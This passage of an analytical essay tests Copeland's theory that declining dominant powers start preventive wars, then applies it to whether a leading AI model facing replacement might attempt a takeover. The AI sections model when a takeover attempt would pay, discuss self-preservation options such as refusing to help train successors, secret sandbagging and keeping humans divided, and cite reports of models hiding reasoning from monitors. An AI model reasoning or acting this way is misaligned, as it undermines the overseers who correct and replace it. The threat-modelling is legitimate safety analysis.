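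Copeland attributes the great crises of the Cold War to power oscillations, or short-term losses of power. In June 1948 the western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany and were preparing to found a West German state. Stalin, who stood to lose influence over the strongest economy in Europe, cut the land routes to West Berlin. Before 1961 East Germany lost so many skilled workers to the West that its survival seemed uncertain. Khrushchev again put pressure on Berlin, and in August 1961 the East German government built the wall.

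In 1962 the United States feared a sudden loss of relative power, because Soviet missiles in Cuba would have sharply increased the number of warheads able to reach American cities. Copeland argues that Kennedy accepted a real danger of war to have them removed. In his reply to Trachtenberg, he says the United States risked war to get a better peace, whereas Germany in 1914 wanted the war itself.

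On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told his colleagues that the missiles posed no real military problem, only a domestic political one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. If McNamara's view was close to Kennedy's, domestic politics and credibility caused the crisis more than the balance of power did. Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to make up for American nuclear superiority. Both sides were therefore reacting to an unfavourable balance, and an analyst can choose either one as the declining power depending on which week the account begins.

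This is a general weakness of the milder branch of the theory. It allows for concessions, threats, crises and war, depending on how leaders judge the decline and the available remedies. An analyst who infers those judgements from what the leaders did will always find that the theory fits. NSC-68 is valuable because its authors recorded their forecast and their options before anyone knew the outcome.

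### Seven older wars

Copeland also considers seven wars between 431 BC and 1815. Three took place in systems he regards as bipolar. Sparta fought Athens in the Peloponnesian War. Carthage fought Rome from 218 BC, when Rome could already draw on far more soldiers. France went to war in 1521 against Charles V, who had inherited Spain, the Netherlands and the Austrian lands and had recently become emperor.

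The other four are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years War and the Napoleonic Wars. Louis's attack in 1688 fits the theory fairly well. France had the strongest army in Europe, but Austria was winning its war against the Ottomans and could soon turn its forces west. Napoleon is a harder case. Britain's economy was outgrowing France's, as the theory requires, but he kept conquering after each victory, which suggests he wanted more than security.

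Evidence about what leaders expected is also thinner for earlier cases. No Carthaginian account of the war with Rome survives, so the evidence for what Hannibal thought about the next twenty years comes from Greek and Roman writers. Like Copeland's modern cases, these earlier ones all ended in war or crisis, and larger collections such as Lebow's are needed to judge how typical they are.

Copeland admits that the Seven Years' War is an anomaly. Frederick the Great of Prussia began the fighting on the continent by invading Saxony in August 1756, after learning that Austria and Russia were planning to attack him. Prussia had about four million people and France about twenty-five million, so Frederick fell far short of the superiority that Copeland's theory requires. Fear led him to attack despite this weakness, and Japan did the same in 1941. Moltke's doubts about France suggest that Germany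 in 1914 was closer to this pattern than Copeland allows.

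## How often decline has led to war

Copeland finds that a state's fear of decline lay behind all thirteen of the wars and crises he studied, from the Peloponnesian War to the Cuban missile crisis. Even if he is right about every one, these cases can't show how often fear of decline leads to such conflicts, because all thirteen ended in war or a dangerous confrontation.

Copeland's thirteen cases are not enough to calculate how often fear of decline led to conflict, because they would look the same however many times great powers had feared decline. If great powers had feared decline only twenty times, and thirteen of those episodes ended in conflict, the rate would be 65 per cent. If they had feared it two hundred times, and the same thirteen episodes ended in conflict, the rate would be 6.5 per cent.

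This problem is common in research on war. Siverson and Ward, in *The Long Peace*, cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who complained of a "curious bias" towards studying what happened rather than what didn't. They add that researchers tend to examine wars without comparing them with peace.

Copeland argues that decline is common but major war is rare, and that his other conditions explain the difference. In his account, most declining states are too weak to win, expect a shallow or temporary fall, or have a safer remedy. This explanation is reasonable, but it needs evidence from states that did not fight. A fair test would start with every great power whose leaders expected it to decline, whether or not it went to war. Researchers would judge each condition from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, then compare how often war followed when all the conditions were present and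 when some were missing. The closest existing studies each do part of this.

### Lebow's wars since 1648

In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), Lebow tried to include every war within a defined class. He and Valentino listed the interstate wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one dominant, great or rising power, which came to 93 of roughly 150 interstate wars. Lebow then used histories and some original documents to decide who started each war and why. He did not treat formal declarations as decisive, so he counts Germany as the initiator of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 because Bismarck goaded France into declaring it.

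Lebow sorted the motives for war into security, material interest, standing, revenge and "other", and allowed a war to have more than one. By his count, standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, accounts for 62 of the 107 motives, or 58 per cent. Security, the motive that Copeland assumes all states have, accounts for 19, or 18 per cent.

Lebow's count of 19 wars fought for security is low even though he says he classed doubtful cases as security and included any war fought to preserve territory, independence or a regime. Some of these wars had no preventive motive, so the number of preventive wars may be lower than 19.

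However, Lebow's coding of motives is open to dispute in the cases that matter most to Copeland. He records both security and standing for 1914, though he thinks standing came first. He files Hitler's attacks on western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other" because he believes they defy rational explanation, and he lists Copeland's book among the attempts to explain them that he finds unconvincing. Lebow acknowledges that scholars tend to read motives in the light of their own theories. Someone who accepted Copeland's account of the world wars would code them differently, so Lebow's totals can't show which account is right.

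The article's counts also vary from page to page. It gives 93 or 94 wars, 107 or 120 initiators, and 18 or 19 wars fought for security, but these differences hardly affect the argument. The count for rising powers varies more: they start 29 wars on one page and 16 on another. Dominant powers start 24 or 21. Lebow reports how many years states spent in each category, so readers can check whether the larger discrepancy matters.

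| Type of state | Total years in the category | Wars started | Wars started per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 247 | 21–24 | 8.5–9.7 |
| Great | 1,259 | 49 | 3.9 |
| Rising | 643 | 16–29 | 2.5–4.5 |
| Declining, formerly great | 498 | 11 | 2.2 |

On any combination of these counts, dominant powers started wars about two to four times as often as rising powers, which favours Copeland over Organski. The low rate for declining powers is less of a problem for Copeland than it looks, because Lebow uses the term for states such as the Ottoman Empire, which had already lost most of their strength. When these and other weak states attacked great powers, they usually wanted to recover lost territory, so they were reacting to a past defeat more than to a forecast of decline.

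Lebow's findings about whom dominant powers attacked are much less helpful to Copeland. None of the dominant powers' 21 wars was against a rising power. They attacked weak states 12 times, and most of the great powers they fought looked like easy targets. In Lebow's view, they went to war because they thought they were strong enough to become stronger, and no rising power seriously threatened them. Copeland's theory instead predicts that dominant powers attack a state because they fear it.

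But this result depends heavily on which states count as dominant. Nearly all the dominant-power years belong to France between 1659 and 1815 and the United States since the First World War. Lebow's list classifies Germany as an ordinary great power from 1871 to 1945 and Russia as a great power in 1914, so Copeland's most important case, a dominant Germany attacking a rising Russia, can't appear in the data as he describes it. Elsewhere in the article, Lebow gives Nazi Germany as an example of a dominant power seeking hegemony. If he had coded Germany that way throughout, its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, which he lists as a rising power until that year, would be a dominant power's attack on a rising one.

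The same ambiguity affects a finding that would support Copeland. Lebow writes that dominant powers caused all the wars since 1648 in which most of the great powers took part, but his table of nine such wars lists a dominant power among the initiators of only five. He attributes the War of the Austrian Succession to a rising Prussia, and the Crimean War to Russia, which he classes as a great power but not a dominant one. He attributes neither world war to a dominant power, though counting Germany as dominant would raise the total to seven. Dominant powers seem to have started most of the largest wars, but not all of them.

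Lebow also thinks the initiators rarely wanted wars this large. In six of the nine cases, including 1914, they expected a short war against a weaker opponent and misjudged who would intervene. Copeland's theory allows for wars that grow out of risky policies, but its central claim is about leaders who knowingly choose a major war. If Lebow is right, that choice is rare even among states that start very large wars.

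In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examines all significant uses of force between states since 1945 and finds serious miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them. In many cases, there is no evidence that the initiators tried to work out the balance of power. This is a problem for Copeland's theory, in which leaders forecast that balance many years ahead. But no two great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, and leaders may think harder about a war that could destroy their state than about an intervention abroad.

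Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, also examined cases in which one power overtook another. They found that these transitions were very rare, usually peaceful, and more often the result of a war than the cause of one, and that wars between rising and dominant powers were infrequent. These findings count directly against power transition theory. They also make it harder to test Copeland's theory by looking for wars around a transition, since a state may lose its rank because it fought.

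How rare decline appears depends on how power is measured. Lebow and Valentino ranked states by multiplying economic output by population. On that ranking, Russia led Europe from the early eighteenth century until the United States passed it in 1895, and China overtook the United States in the 1980s. But people at the time saw France as the leading power until 1815, and then Britain. Lebow attributes the difference partly to how much states chose to spend on their armies. A statistical decline that nobody noticed at the time is little help in testing Copeland's theory.

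Lebow's data and Copeland's cases are both limited because they include no "non-wars", as Lebow calls them. Counting years of peace gives a rate for dominant powers in general, but it doesn't separate those that expected to decline from those that felt secure.

### What declining powers usually do

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, selected their cases by decline rather than by war. They found eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the ranking of world economic output and did not regain it for at least five years. They report in a Belfer Center summary of the study, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, that the declining state retrenched in between eleven and fifteen of these cases, meaning it cut its foreign commitments to match its means. War broke out close to the loss of rank in between one and four cases, or 6 to 22 per cent.

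Parent told Notre Dame Research that decline is "one of the biggest causes of peace". Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years they cut their military personnel by 0.8 per cent, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 per cent. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power. States that declined faster also retrenched more, which is hard to reconcile with Levy's suggestion that a fast shift in power may be especially dangerous.

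These are the best figures available on what usually follows a decline, and they show that declining powers do not normally fight. They are less informative about Copeland's narrower claim, which concerns only the strongest military power. A state can enter this sample by falling from fourth place to fifth, and it may give up fourth place much more readily than first. A later book by MacDonald and Parent examines sixteen declines, some of hegemons and others of middle-ranking states (Defense One, 2018).

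MacDonald and Parent's definition of decline could also lead them to miss the wars that Copeland's theory predicts, because they count wars near completed transitions, and a preventive war happens before the overtaking. A state that attacks its rival and wins may never lose its rank, so it would not enter the sample. A state that attacks and loses may enter later, after the war has ruined its economy.

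Robert Ross makes a related objection in *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of several books on power transitions. He argues that MacDonald and Parent leave out the cases most likely to tempt a declining power into preventive war. Almost none of the states they study faced an immediate threat to their survival when they decided to retrench. Ross sees one exception, Britain in 1908, which faced growing German power, but he says it should not count as a retrenching state. Britain launched its first Dreadnought battleship in 1906 and raised its naval budget every year until the war.

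MacDonald and Parent find that a pre-eminent state has difficulty retrenching, and that a state in a bipolar system is less likely to retrench because it has no other great power to share the burden of containing its rival. Copeland regards the same circumstances as dangerous. MacDonald and Parent's general finding that declining states are cautious is therefore compatible with his view that a dominant state facing a single rival is much less cautious.

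Some declines are also reversible. By MacDonald and Parent's broadest definition of retrenchment, six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their former rank, while none of the declining states that did not retrench did. In Copeland's terms, those six had a remedy short of war, and a leader who assumed that their decline was inevitable would have been wrong.

Copeland's theory also depends on what the declining state expects its rival to do. Joshua Shifrinson, whose book Ross also reviews, argues that a rising state's treatment of a declining one depends on how much military strength the declining state has left and whether it could help the riser against a third power. In a multipolar system, a riser may support a weakening state to keep it as a counterweight. In a bipolar system it has no such reason, and if the declining state is also militarily weak, the riser tries to weaken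 it further. Fear of the riser would then be more justified in a bipolar system, which gives Copeland's view of polarity some support.

Shifrinson's evidence comes from American and Soviet policy towards Britain after 1945 and American policy towards the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. Ross objects that the rising states had little reason to go to war in either case. Britain clearly could no longer remain a first-rank power, and nuclear weapons ruled out an attack on the Soviet Union. These cases show how rising states treat a state that has already declined a long way, but not how they would treat one that could still fight back.

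### Statistical tests of the preventive motive

Unlike case studies of wars, statistical studies can include pairs of states that stayed at peace. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) set out a way to identify a preventive motive and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. If this is right, Copeland's selection of wars would be misleading, because a motive that is common all the time would also be common before wars.

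If Levy is right that the usual measures of power miss sudden gains in military power, Lemke could have found no effect even if the motive matters.

Bell and Johnson tried to measure expectations more directly in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for what leaders expected. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it. This finding supports the preventive-war hypothesis and contradicts Lemke's result. The finding also fits Copeland's emphasis on expectations, although the forecasts may differ from what governments believed.

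It also provides no direct evidence about dominance, because the hypothesis applies to any state that expects its rival to grow stronger. Even if the effect is real, war may remain very unlikely. If a rival's expected rise doubled the risk of war in a given year from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a large enough sample could detect the effect, but 998 years in 1,000 would pass without a war.

A later paper, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), models governments that borrow to pay for war and concludes that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. That would make the depth of a decline matter more than its inevitability, whereas Copeland requires both. The conclusion about extreme shifts comes from the model. The paper also extends Lemke's test to pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, but uses it to show that wars are likelier when governments pay higher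 interest.

According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), there is still no consensus on even the simpler question of whether military disputes are more likely between equals or when one side is far stronger. With so few great powers and major wars, it is hard to see how statistics could isolate the effect of Copeland's full set of conditions.

### Whether democracies fight preventive wars

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller offers a different explanation of why some declining powers stay at peace. He claims that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, while declining authoritarian leaders had preferred to start one. Democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the rising state was also a democracy. Schweller doesn't claim that autocracies always attack.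 France under Napoleon III, for example, stayed out of the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, although the winner was likely to unite much of Germany.

Schweller thinks democratic voters and institutions make leaders reluctant to start a dangerous war with a strong opponent over a threat that has not yet appeared, but do much less to stop them from attacking a weak state. American leaders have sometimes made similar claims. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman calling preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States".

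The United States then invaded Iraq in 2003. A few weeks earlier, the Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) had said that the invasion would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought. The invasion refutes the broad version of Schweller's claim, but not the version about strong opponents, since Iraq was far weaker than the United States.

Levy considers even the narrower claim too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. One of Levy's studies of democracy and preventive war is about Israel's partly preventive attack on Egypt in 1956. American attitudes to preventive war have also changed over time, Levy notes, so a taboo against it may not protect a rival permanently.

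Regime type and Copeland's own conditions often predict the same outcome, which is a difficulty for his theory. He says the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s because American decline was neither deep nor inevitable, but Schweller can explain the same restraint by American democracy. Britain and France raise the same problem. They didn't go to war when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, though they still had time to act before Germany finished rearming. Levy reports Scott Silverstone's argument that their leaders feared a preventive war would divide the public and leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate order. Levy's own explanation, that British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, is closer to Copeland's.

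The best test would be a case in which a democracy met all of Copeland's conditions and faced an equally strong rival. If it stayed at peace, regime type would be the better explanation. Such cases are scarce, and most large wars since 1648 began before democracies were common.

### Britain's decline and the end of the Soviet Union

Two of the most important declines in modern history ended without a war between the declining power and its rival. Britain accepted American leadership in the western hemisphere around 1900, and the Soviet Union lost its allies and then broke up between 1989 and 1991. The judgements about both cases in the table are inferences from Copeland's conditions.

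| Condition | Britain and the United States, about 1895–1905 | The Soviet Union and the United States, 1989–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Doubtful: Britain led at sea, but would have had to defend Canada by land | Rough nuclear equality, but a much weaker economy |
| Polarity | Multipolar, so Britain needed a marked lead | Bipolar, so rough equality could be enough |
| Depth | Loss of influence far from home | Loss of allies, then of the state itself |
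| Inevitability | Largely met, given American land and population | Clearer afterwards than at the time |
| Lack of milder remedies | Not met: concessions were affordable | Doubtful: leaders tried reform and better relations |
| Fear of the riser | Limited | Present, but nuclear weapons made an attack unlikely |

Britain met very few of the conditions. A war in North America would have left it exposed to other great powers in Europe, and its disputes with Washington didn't threaten the British Isles. Ross argues that Britain's conflicts with the United States are therefore not comparable with those between European neighbours. He holds that the wars power transition theories try to explain take place in the great powers' home regions, where their survival is at stake.

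Kori Schake gives more weight to shared political values, arguing that Britain accommodated the United States because both were liberal democracies and saw themselves as different from other countries. In Copeland's terms, this would have reduced Britain's fear of American intentions. Ross is unconvinced, because Schake's book cites little evidence from British archives that these values decided policy. Britain may simply have judged that the interests in dispute weren't worth a war.

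Stacie Goddard, by contrast, stresses what rising states say. She traces Britain's tolerance of American expansion to President Monroe, who took office in 1817 and appealed to law and free trade. Ross answers that Monroe used more expansionist language at home, which the British could also hear, and that Britain was then suffering a recession and mass protests. Britain may have trusted Monroe because it couldn't risk a quarrel.

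Whichever explanation is right, Britain's restraint is consistent with Copeland's theory but provides only weak support for it, because almost every other theory also predicts peace in this case. Britain's case does show that a leading power can permanently lose first place and still have no good reason to fight.

The Soviet Union is a harder case for Copeland's theory. It had one main rival and an enormous army, and its economy had been stagnating, which Copeland considers one of the most dangerous forms of decline. Eventually the state dissolved. According to Ross, Shifrinson shows that American policy was at first moderately predatory and later intensely so, so Soviet leaders had reason to worry about what a stronger United States would demand.

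Copeland could answer that Soviet leaders didn't think their decline was inevitable. Mikhail Gorbachev chose reform and better relations with the West, which would both count as milder remedies. Lebow suggests that Gorbachev may have exaggerated his ability to achieve what he thought necessary. If so, he misjudged the Soviet Union's prospects, but Copeland's theory bases its predictions on leaders' expectations, even when those are mistaken. By the time reform had clearly failed, the Soviet state was breaking up.

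Nuclear weapons are a simpler explanation for why the Soviet Union did not start a major war as it declined. If it had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an all-out war, a leader concerned only with survival would start one only if waiting carried a greater than 90 per cent risk of destruction in a later one. The United States was very unlikely to attack a state with thousands of nuclear warheads, so waiting was much safer. Copeland makes this argument himself, but by the same reasoning almost any nuclear power would avoid starting a major war, whether or not its decline was deep or inevitable.

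Defeating the United States would also not have fixed the main causes of the Soviet collapse, which were a failing planned economy and republics that wanted to leave. Copeland usually considers decline caused by a rival's growth, which a victorious war can stop. A state declining because of its own institutions may be in deeper trouble and still have less to gain from war.

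## Whether a leading AI model fits the conditions better than its successor

A leading AI model loses its place mainly because other models get better. A misaligned model that took control of AI development could stop this by preventing anyone from training its replacement. It would have good reason to try only if it also met Copeland's other conditions, such as being strong enough to win.

Some writers on AI safety have raised a similar worry in online discussions, without using theories of war. They argue that a misaligned model can't count on a better chance later, because its developers may change its goals through further training, drop it for business reasons or replace it with a stronger model that has different goals. It might then try to seize control despite poor odds because it expects to have no chance if it waits. In one version of the argument, waiting makes the model stronger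 but also more likely to lose its goals or its access, so the best time to act could come well before success is likely.

Critics think this argument assumes too readily that a model would attempt takeover, when a model weaker than the rest of the world combined could try to get what it wants through trade or compromise at far less risk. They also doubt that an early model would have fixed goals or reason carefully about its own future. Without these, some models would act too soon and others would wait too long. One reply is that a model with even a 5 per cent chance of taking over would probably be competent enough to weigh the decision well. Much of this dispute is about how strong a model would be when it had to choose, which is the condition of superiority in Copeland's theory.

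How well a model meets each of Copeland's conditions is a matter of inference.

### A deep and largely inevitable decline

A leading model fits the conditions of deep and inevitable decline better than most states do. Its weights stay largely fixed after release, so it can't improve to match its successor. It also has almost no potential power of its own, whereas even a state with a small population can build some by improving its schools. The computing power, data and researchers that could produce a stronger model belong to the laboratory, which uses them to train the successor.

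The gap can open within months, as scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. When it was introduced, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1 per cent in March (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). By July the highest verified score was 7.78 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

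However, test scores do not measure a model's power. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need on their first attempt. A model could do very well at this without being able to deceive its operators, acquire money or keep itself running.

The score also depends on the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, a program that has the model write each game's rules as code, test them against what happens and use them to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent without the harness and 95.35 per cent with it. The model's weights were the same both times, but the second figure includes reruns of low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort.

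A much smaller system can also come close to the leader's score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a competition using ARC-AGI-3. It ran a compressed open-source model for nine hours on a single graphics card, with no internet connection. The score isn't strictly comparable with Fable 5.2's, because the games and conditions were different. But Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release, and a score of 75.56 doesn't imply that Frieder's system could do the same.

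Zeng and colleagues' result also suggests that a model can become more powerful after release. Better software, more tools and wider permissions can make the same weights more useful, and perhaps more dangerous. But people can usually give the successor the same software and permissions, so the older model may still fall behind.

An older model may also keep most of its ordinary work for some time after it loses first place on the hardest tasks. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing.

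Retirement is a deeper loss for a model than being surpassed, but it is less inevitable. The laboratory can postpone retirement, preserve the weights or bring the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't stop other laboratories from building better models. A model that mainly wanted to keep running might therefore see its decline as reversible, while one that wanted lasting influence probably would not, though models may not want either.

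### Superiority over people

The analogy is weakest where it treats a leading model as a dominant power. The model leads other models, but to take control permanently it would have to defeat people, who own the computers it runs on and control armies, power stations and courts. A model can be the best in the world at mathematics and still have no realistic way to win such a conflict.

Germany, Copeland's main example of a dominant power, was far stronger relative to its opponents than a leading AI model is. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined in 1914, and almost twice as strong as Britain and France together in 1939–40. German generals were less confident than these estimates imply, but Germany could plausibly fight a coalition of great powers for years. There is no evidence that a current AI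 model could do anything comparable.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also treats power as a requirement. He considers only AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He thinks much weaker systems might have conflicting goals but would pose little risk to humanity.

Current models may be approaching Copeland's standard in some respects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds that it is still well behind people in important areas. His definition also leaves out dealing with other people and acting in the physical world, both of which would matter a great deal in a struggle for control. A single expert could not defeat a government,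 so a model would need many copies working together or resources that people had already handed to it.

The best public evidence on superiority comes from reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. It raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

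METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

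The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Copeland's terms, the reviewers were relying on the models' lack of superiority. This was reasonable for the models of July 2026, but it becomes less so with each more capable generation. If a later model had a real chance of winning, people would have to rely on its motives and their own safeguards, the parts of the case METR found less convincing.

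That change may not be gradual. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. So neither people nor the model may know its odds very accurately.

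### Stronger models inside the laboratories

More than two dozen sources told the Axios reporter Madison Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some have hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors.

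Mills also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. This is more serious than cheating on a test but far from taking control of a country. A model that escapes a test environment may still be unable to survive once people notice and start shutting down its copies. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how large the gap with public models is. Even so, their account makes METR's judgement about the July models a poor guide to the strongest models of late November.

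A laboratory's unreleased models also affect which model counts as the declining power. If the laboratory already has a much stronger model in-house, its best released model has lost the lead by the time it is released. Copeland would expect a state in that position to have missed its best opportunity to start a war. The strongest internal model is a better candidate for the dominant power, at least until the laboratory finishes training the next one.

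An internal model may also have more useful access, because it can work on the laboratory's own code and research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. The report also discloses an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to ship. A company could replace such a model without the public ever knowing that it had been the leading one.

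### Whether the system has two powers or many

If people acted together against a single AI system, the conflict would be bipolar, and Copeland's lower requirement of rough equality would apply. Copeland notes that Sparta and Athens were about equally strong when they fought, as were Carthage and Rome. The AI system would still need to be about as strong as all of humanity, which would be extremely hard to achieve.

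The alternative is to count laboratories, states and AI models as separate powers. A model might overtake one laboratory or one small state long before it overtook humanity. But in a multipolar system, it would need a marked lead over each of the others to fit Copeland's conditions. Defeating its own maker wouldn't stop its decline, because other laboratories would go on training stronger models.

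Suppose people's usable power is 100 units, divided equally among ten groups, and a model has 30. The model is three times as strong as any one group, but it would lose to four of them acting together. If the groups distrusted one another so much that only two would fight, the model would be stronger than its opponents. Its chances would depend heavily on how well people cooperated, so a model might try to keep them divided.

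Other AI models could end up on either side. Goldstein allows for a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones, and argues that the bargaining problem is much the same in each case. The difference would matter more in Copeland's theory, because identical copies that reliably worked together could count as one power, while a coalition of models with different goals would have to consider what its strongest member might do after a victory.

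The successor's arrival may also weaken the leading model's position against people. If the successor does what its makers want, they can use it to monitor the older model and to find and fix security holes. The older model would then be less likely to win a conflict with people, even though its abilities stayed the same. This is the clearest way that falling behind another model could become a loss of military power in Copeland's sense. The effect disappears if the successor is also misaligned and prefers to help the older model.

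Polarity may be the wrong idea if people and AI systems live under the same governments. Goldstein suggests that a conflict between them could resemble a civil war, with AI systems forming something like an ethnic group within a country. Unlike great powers, which have their own territory, railways and factories, an AI model depends on electricity and computers that its opponents control, so comparing total strength could easily overstate what the model could do in a fight.

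### How good the odds would have to be

The earlier two-period example of bargaining between states can show how depth of decline and the chance of winning interact. A strike, meaning an attempt to take permanent control, replaces war. The winner gets both prizes, each worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 per period. If the leading model has a chance *p* of winning, a strike is worth 2*p* − 0.2 to it.

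Suppose people offer the model a share *s* of the first prize, as some influence over matters it cares about, and the model expects to be retired by the second period and get nothing then. Peace is worth *s* to the model, so it gains by striking only if *p* is greater than (*s* + 0.2)/2. If it expected a share *r* after retirement, for instance because it trusted its makers to look after its interests, *p* would have to be greater than (*s* + *r* + 0.2)/2.

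| Share today | Share expected after retirement | A strike pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |

The depth of the expected decline has a large effect on the chance of winning a model needs. A model with half the prize today needs a 60 per cent chance if it expects to keep that share, but only 35 per cent if it expects to lose everything. Since no decline is deeper than losing everything, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning would still fall far short of the chance it needs, however deep its decline.

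The 10 per cent floor in the first row comes entirely from the loss a strike would cause the model. A model that expected its makers to shut it down anyway might think it had nothing to lose by failing. Without that loss, the condition is that *p* is greater than *s*/2 when nothing follows retirement. If the model also had no share today, any chance of success would be worth taking, which is the strongest version of the argument for acting early.

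Even if a weak model would lose nothing by failing, a small stake in peace would be enough to deter it. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, a strike is worth 0.002, so peace is the better choice if the model's share under peace is worth more than that. The argument that a weak model would strike in desperation therefore requires that the model get almost nothing it wants from its present situation and lose nothing by failing.

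A model might also misjudge its chance of success. If it had a share of 0.5 and believed it had a 40 per cent chance, it would strike even if its real chance were 1 per cent. An overconfident model could therefore believe it met Copeland's condition of superiority. It would probably fail, and could do serious damage. Its failure would also warn people about later models, if they recognised it as a failed strike.

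### What a model could do short of a strike

Copeland's rational leader goes to war only as a last resort, and a model would also have milder options. It could ask its makers to keep it in service longer or to preserve its weights. In return, it could offer good work or honest information about its goals. It could also look for allies among people who wanted to keep using it, like the users who persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for longer.

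A model could also decline to help build its successor, which would give it some leverage if the laboratory relied on it for research. METR's finding about the early warning threshold suggests that this reliance is growing. Goldstein imagines AI systems first acting collectively by going on strike against the companies that employ them, long before they could fight a war.

Refusal might fail because the laboratory could give the work to another model or to people. Refusal would also reveal that the model's goals conflict with those of its makers, who might then retrain it or withdraw it sooner. Copeland's hard-line policies carry the same danger.

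In the two-period example, suppose a model that refuses successfully keeps its share *s* for both periods, while one that fails is retired immediately and gets nothing. Refusing is then worth more than cooperating only if it works more than half the time, which is a demanding condition. With *s* at 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance of success, refusal is worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for cooperation and −0.18 for a strike with a 1 per cent chance of winning. A rational model would therefore refuse to help but would not strike.

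A misaligned model might instead refuse secretly by deliberately doing poor work, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats sandbagging across many tasks as a separate threat. It concludes that the company would probably mitigate any catastrophic harm from such sandbagging if the misalignment were of a kind it already knows about or appeared only in particular contexts. Sandbagging avoids open confrontation, but it may do little to protect a model whose makers can compare its work with that of other models.

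The leading model could also influence its successor's goals. If the successor wanted what the leading model wanted, losing power to it would be more like handing over to an ally than being conquered, and the leading model might then prefer a stronger successor. Models from the same laboratory could already have similar goals because the laboratory trains them in similar ways, which would make them a less dangerous pair than models from rival laboratories. But if the shared goals were bad, the similarity would make things worse for people.

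Copeland's theory requires that a declining power have no milder remedy than war. A leading model does not meet this condition as long as a milder option offers better prospects than attempting a takeover. A misaligned model that reasoned like one of Copeland's leaders would be more likely to bargain, refuse or underperform than to attempt a takeover with poor odds of success.

### Why the successor has more reason to wait

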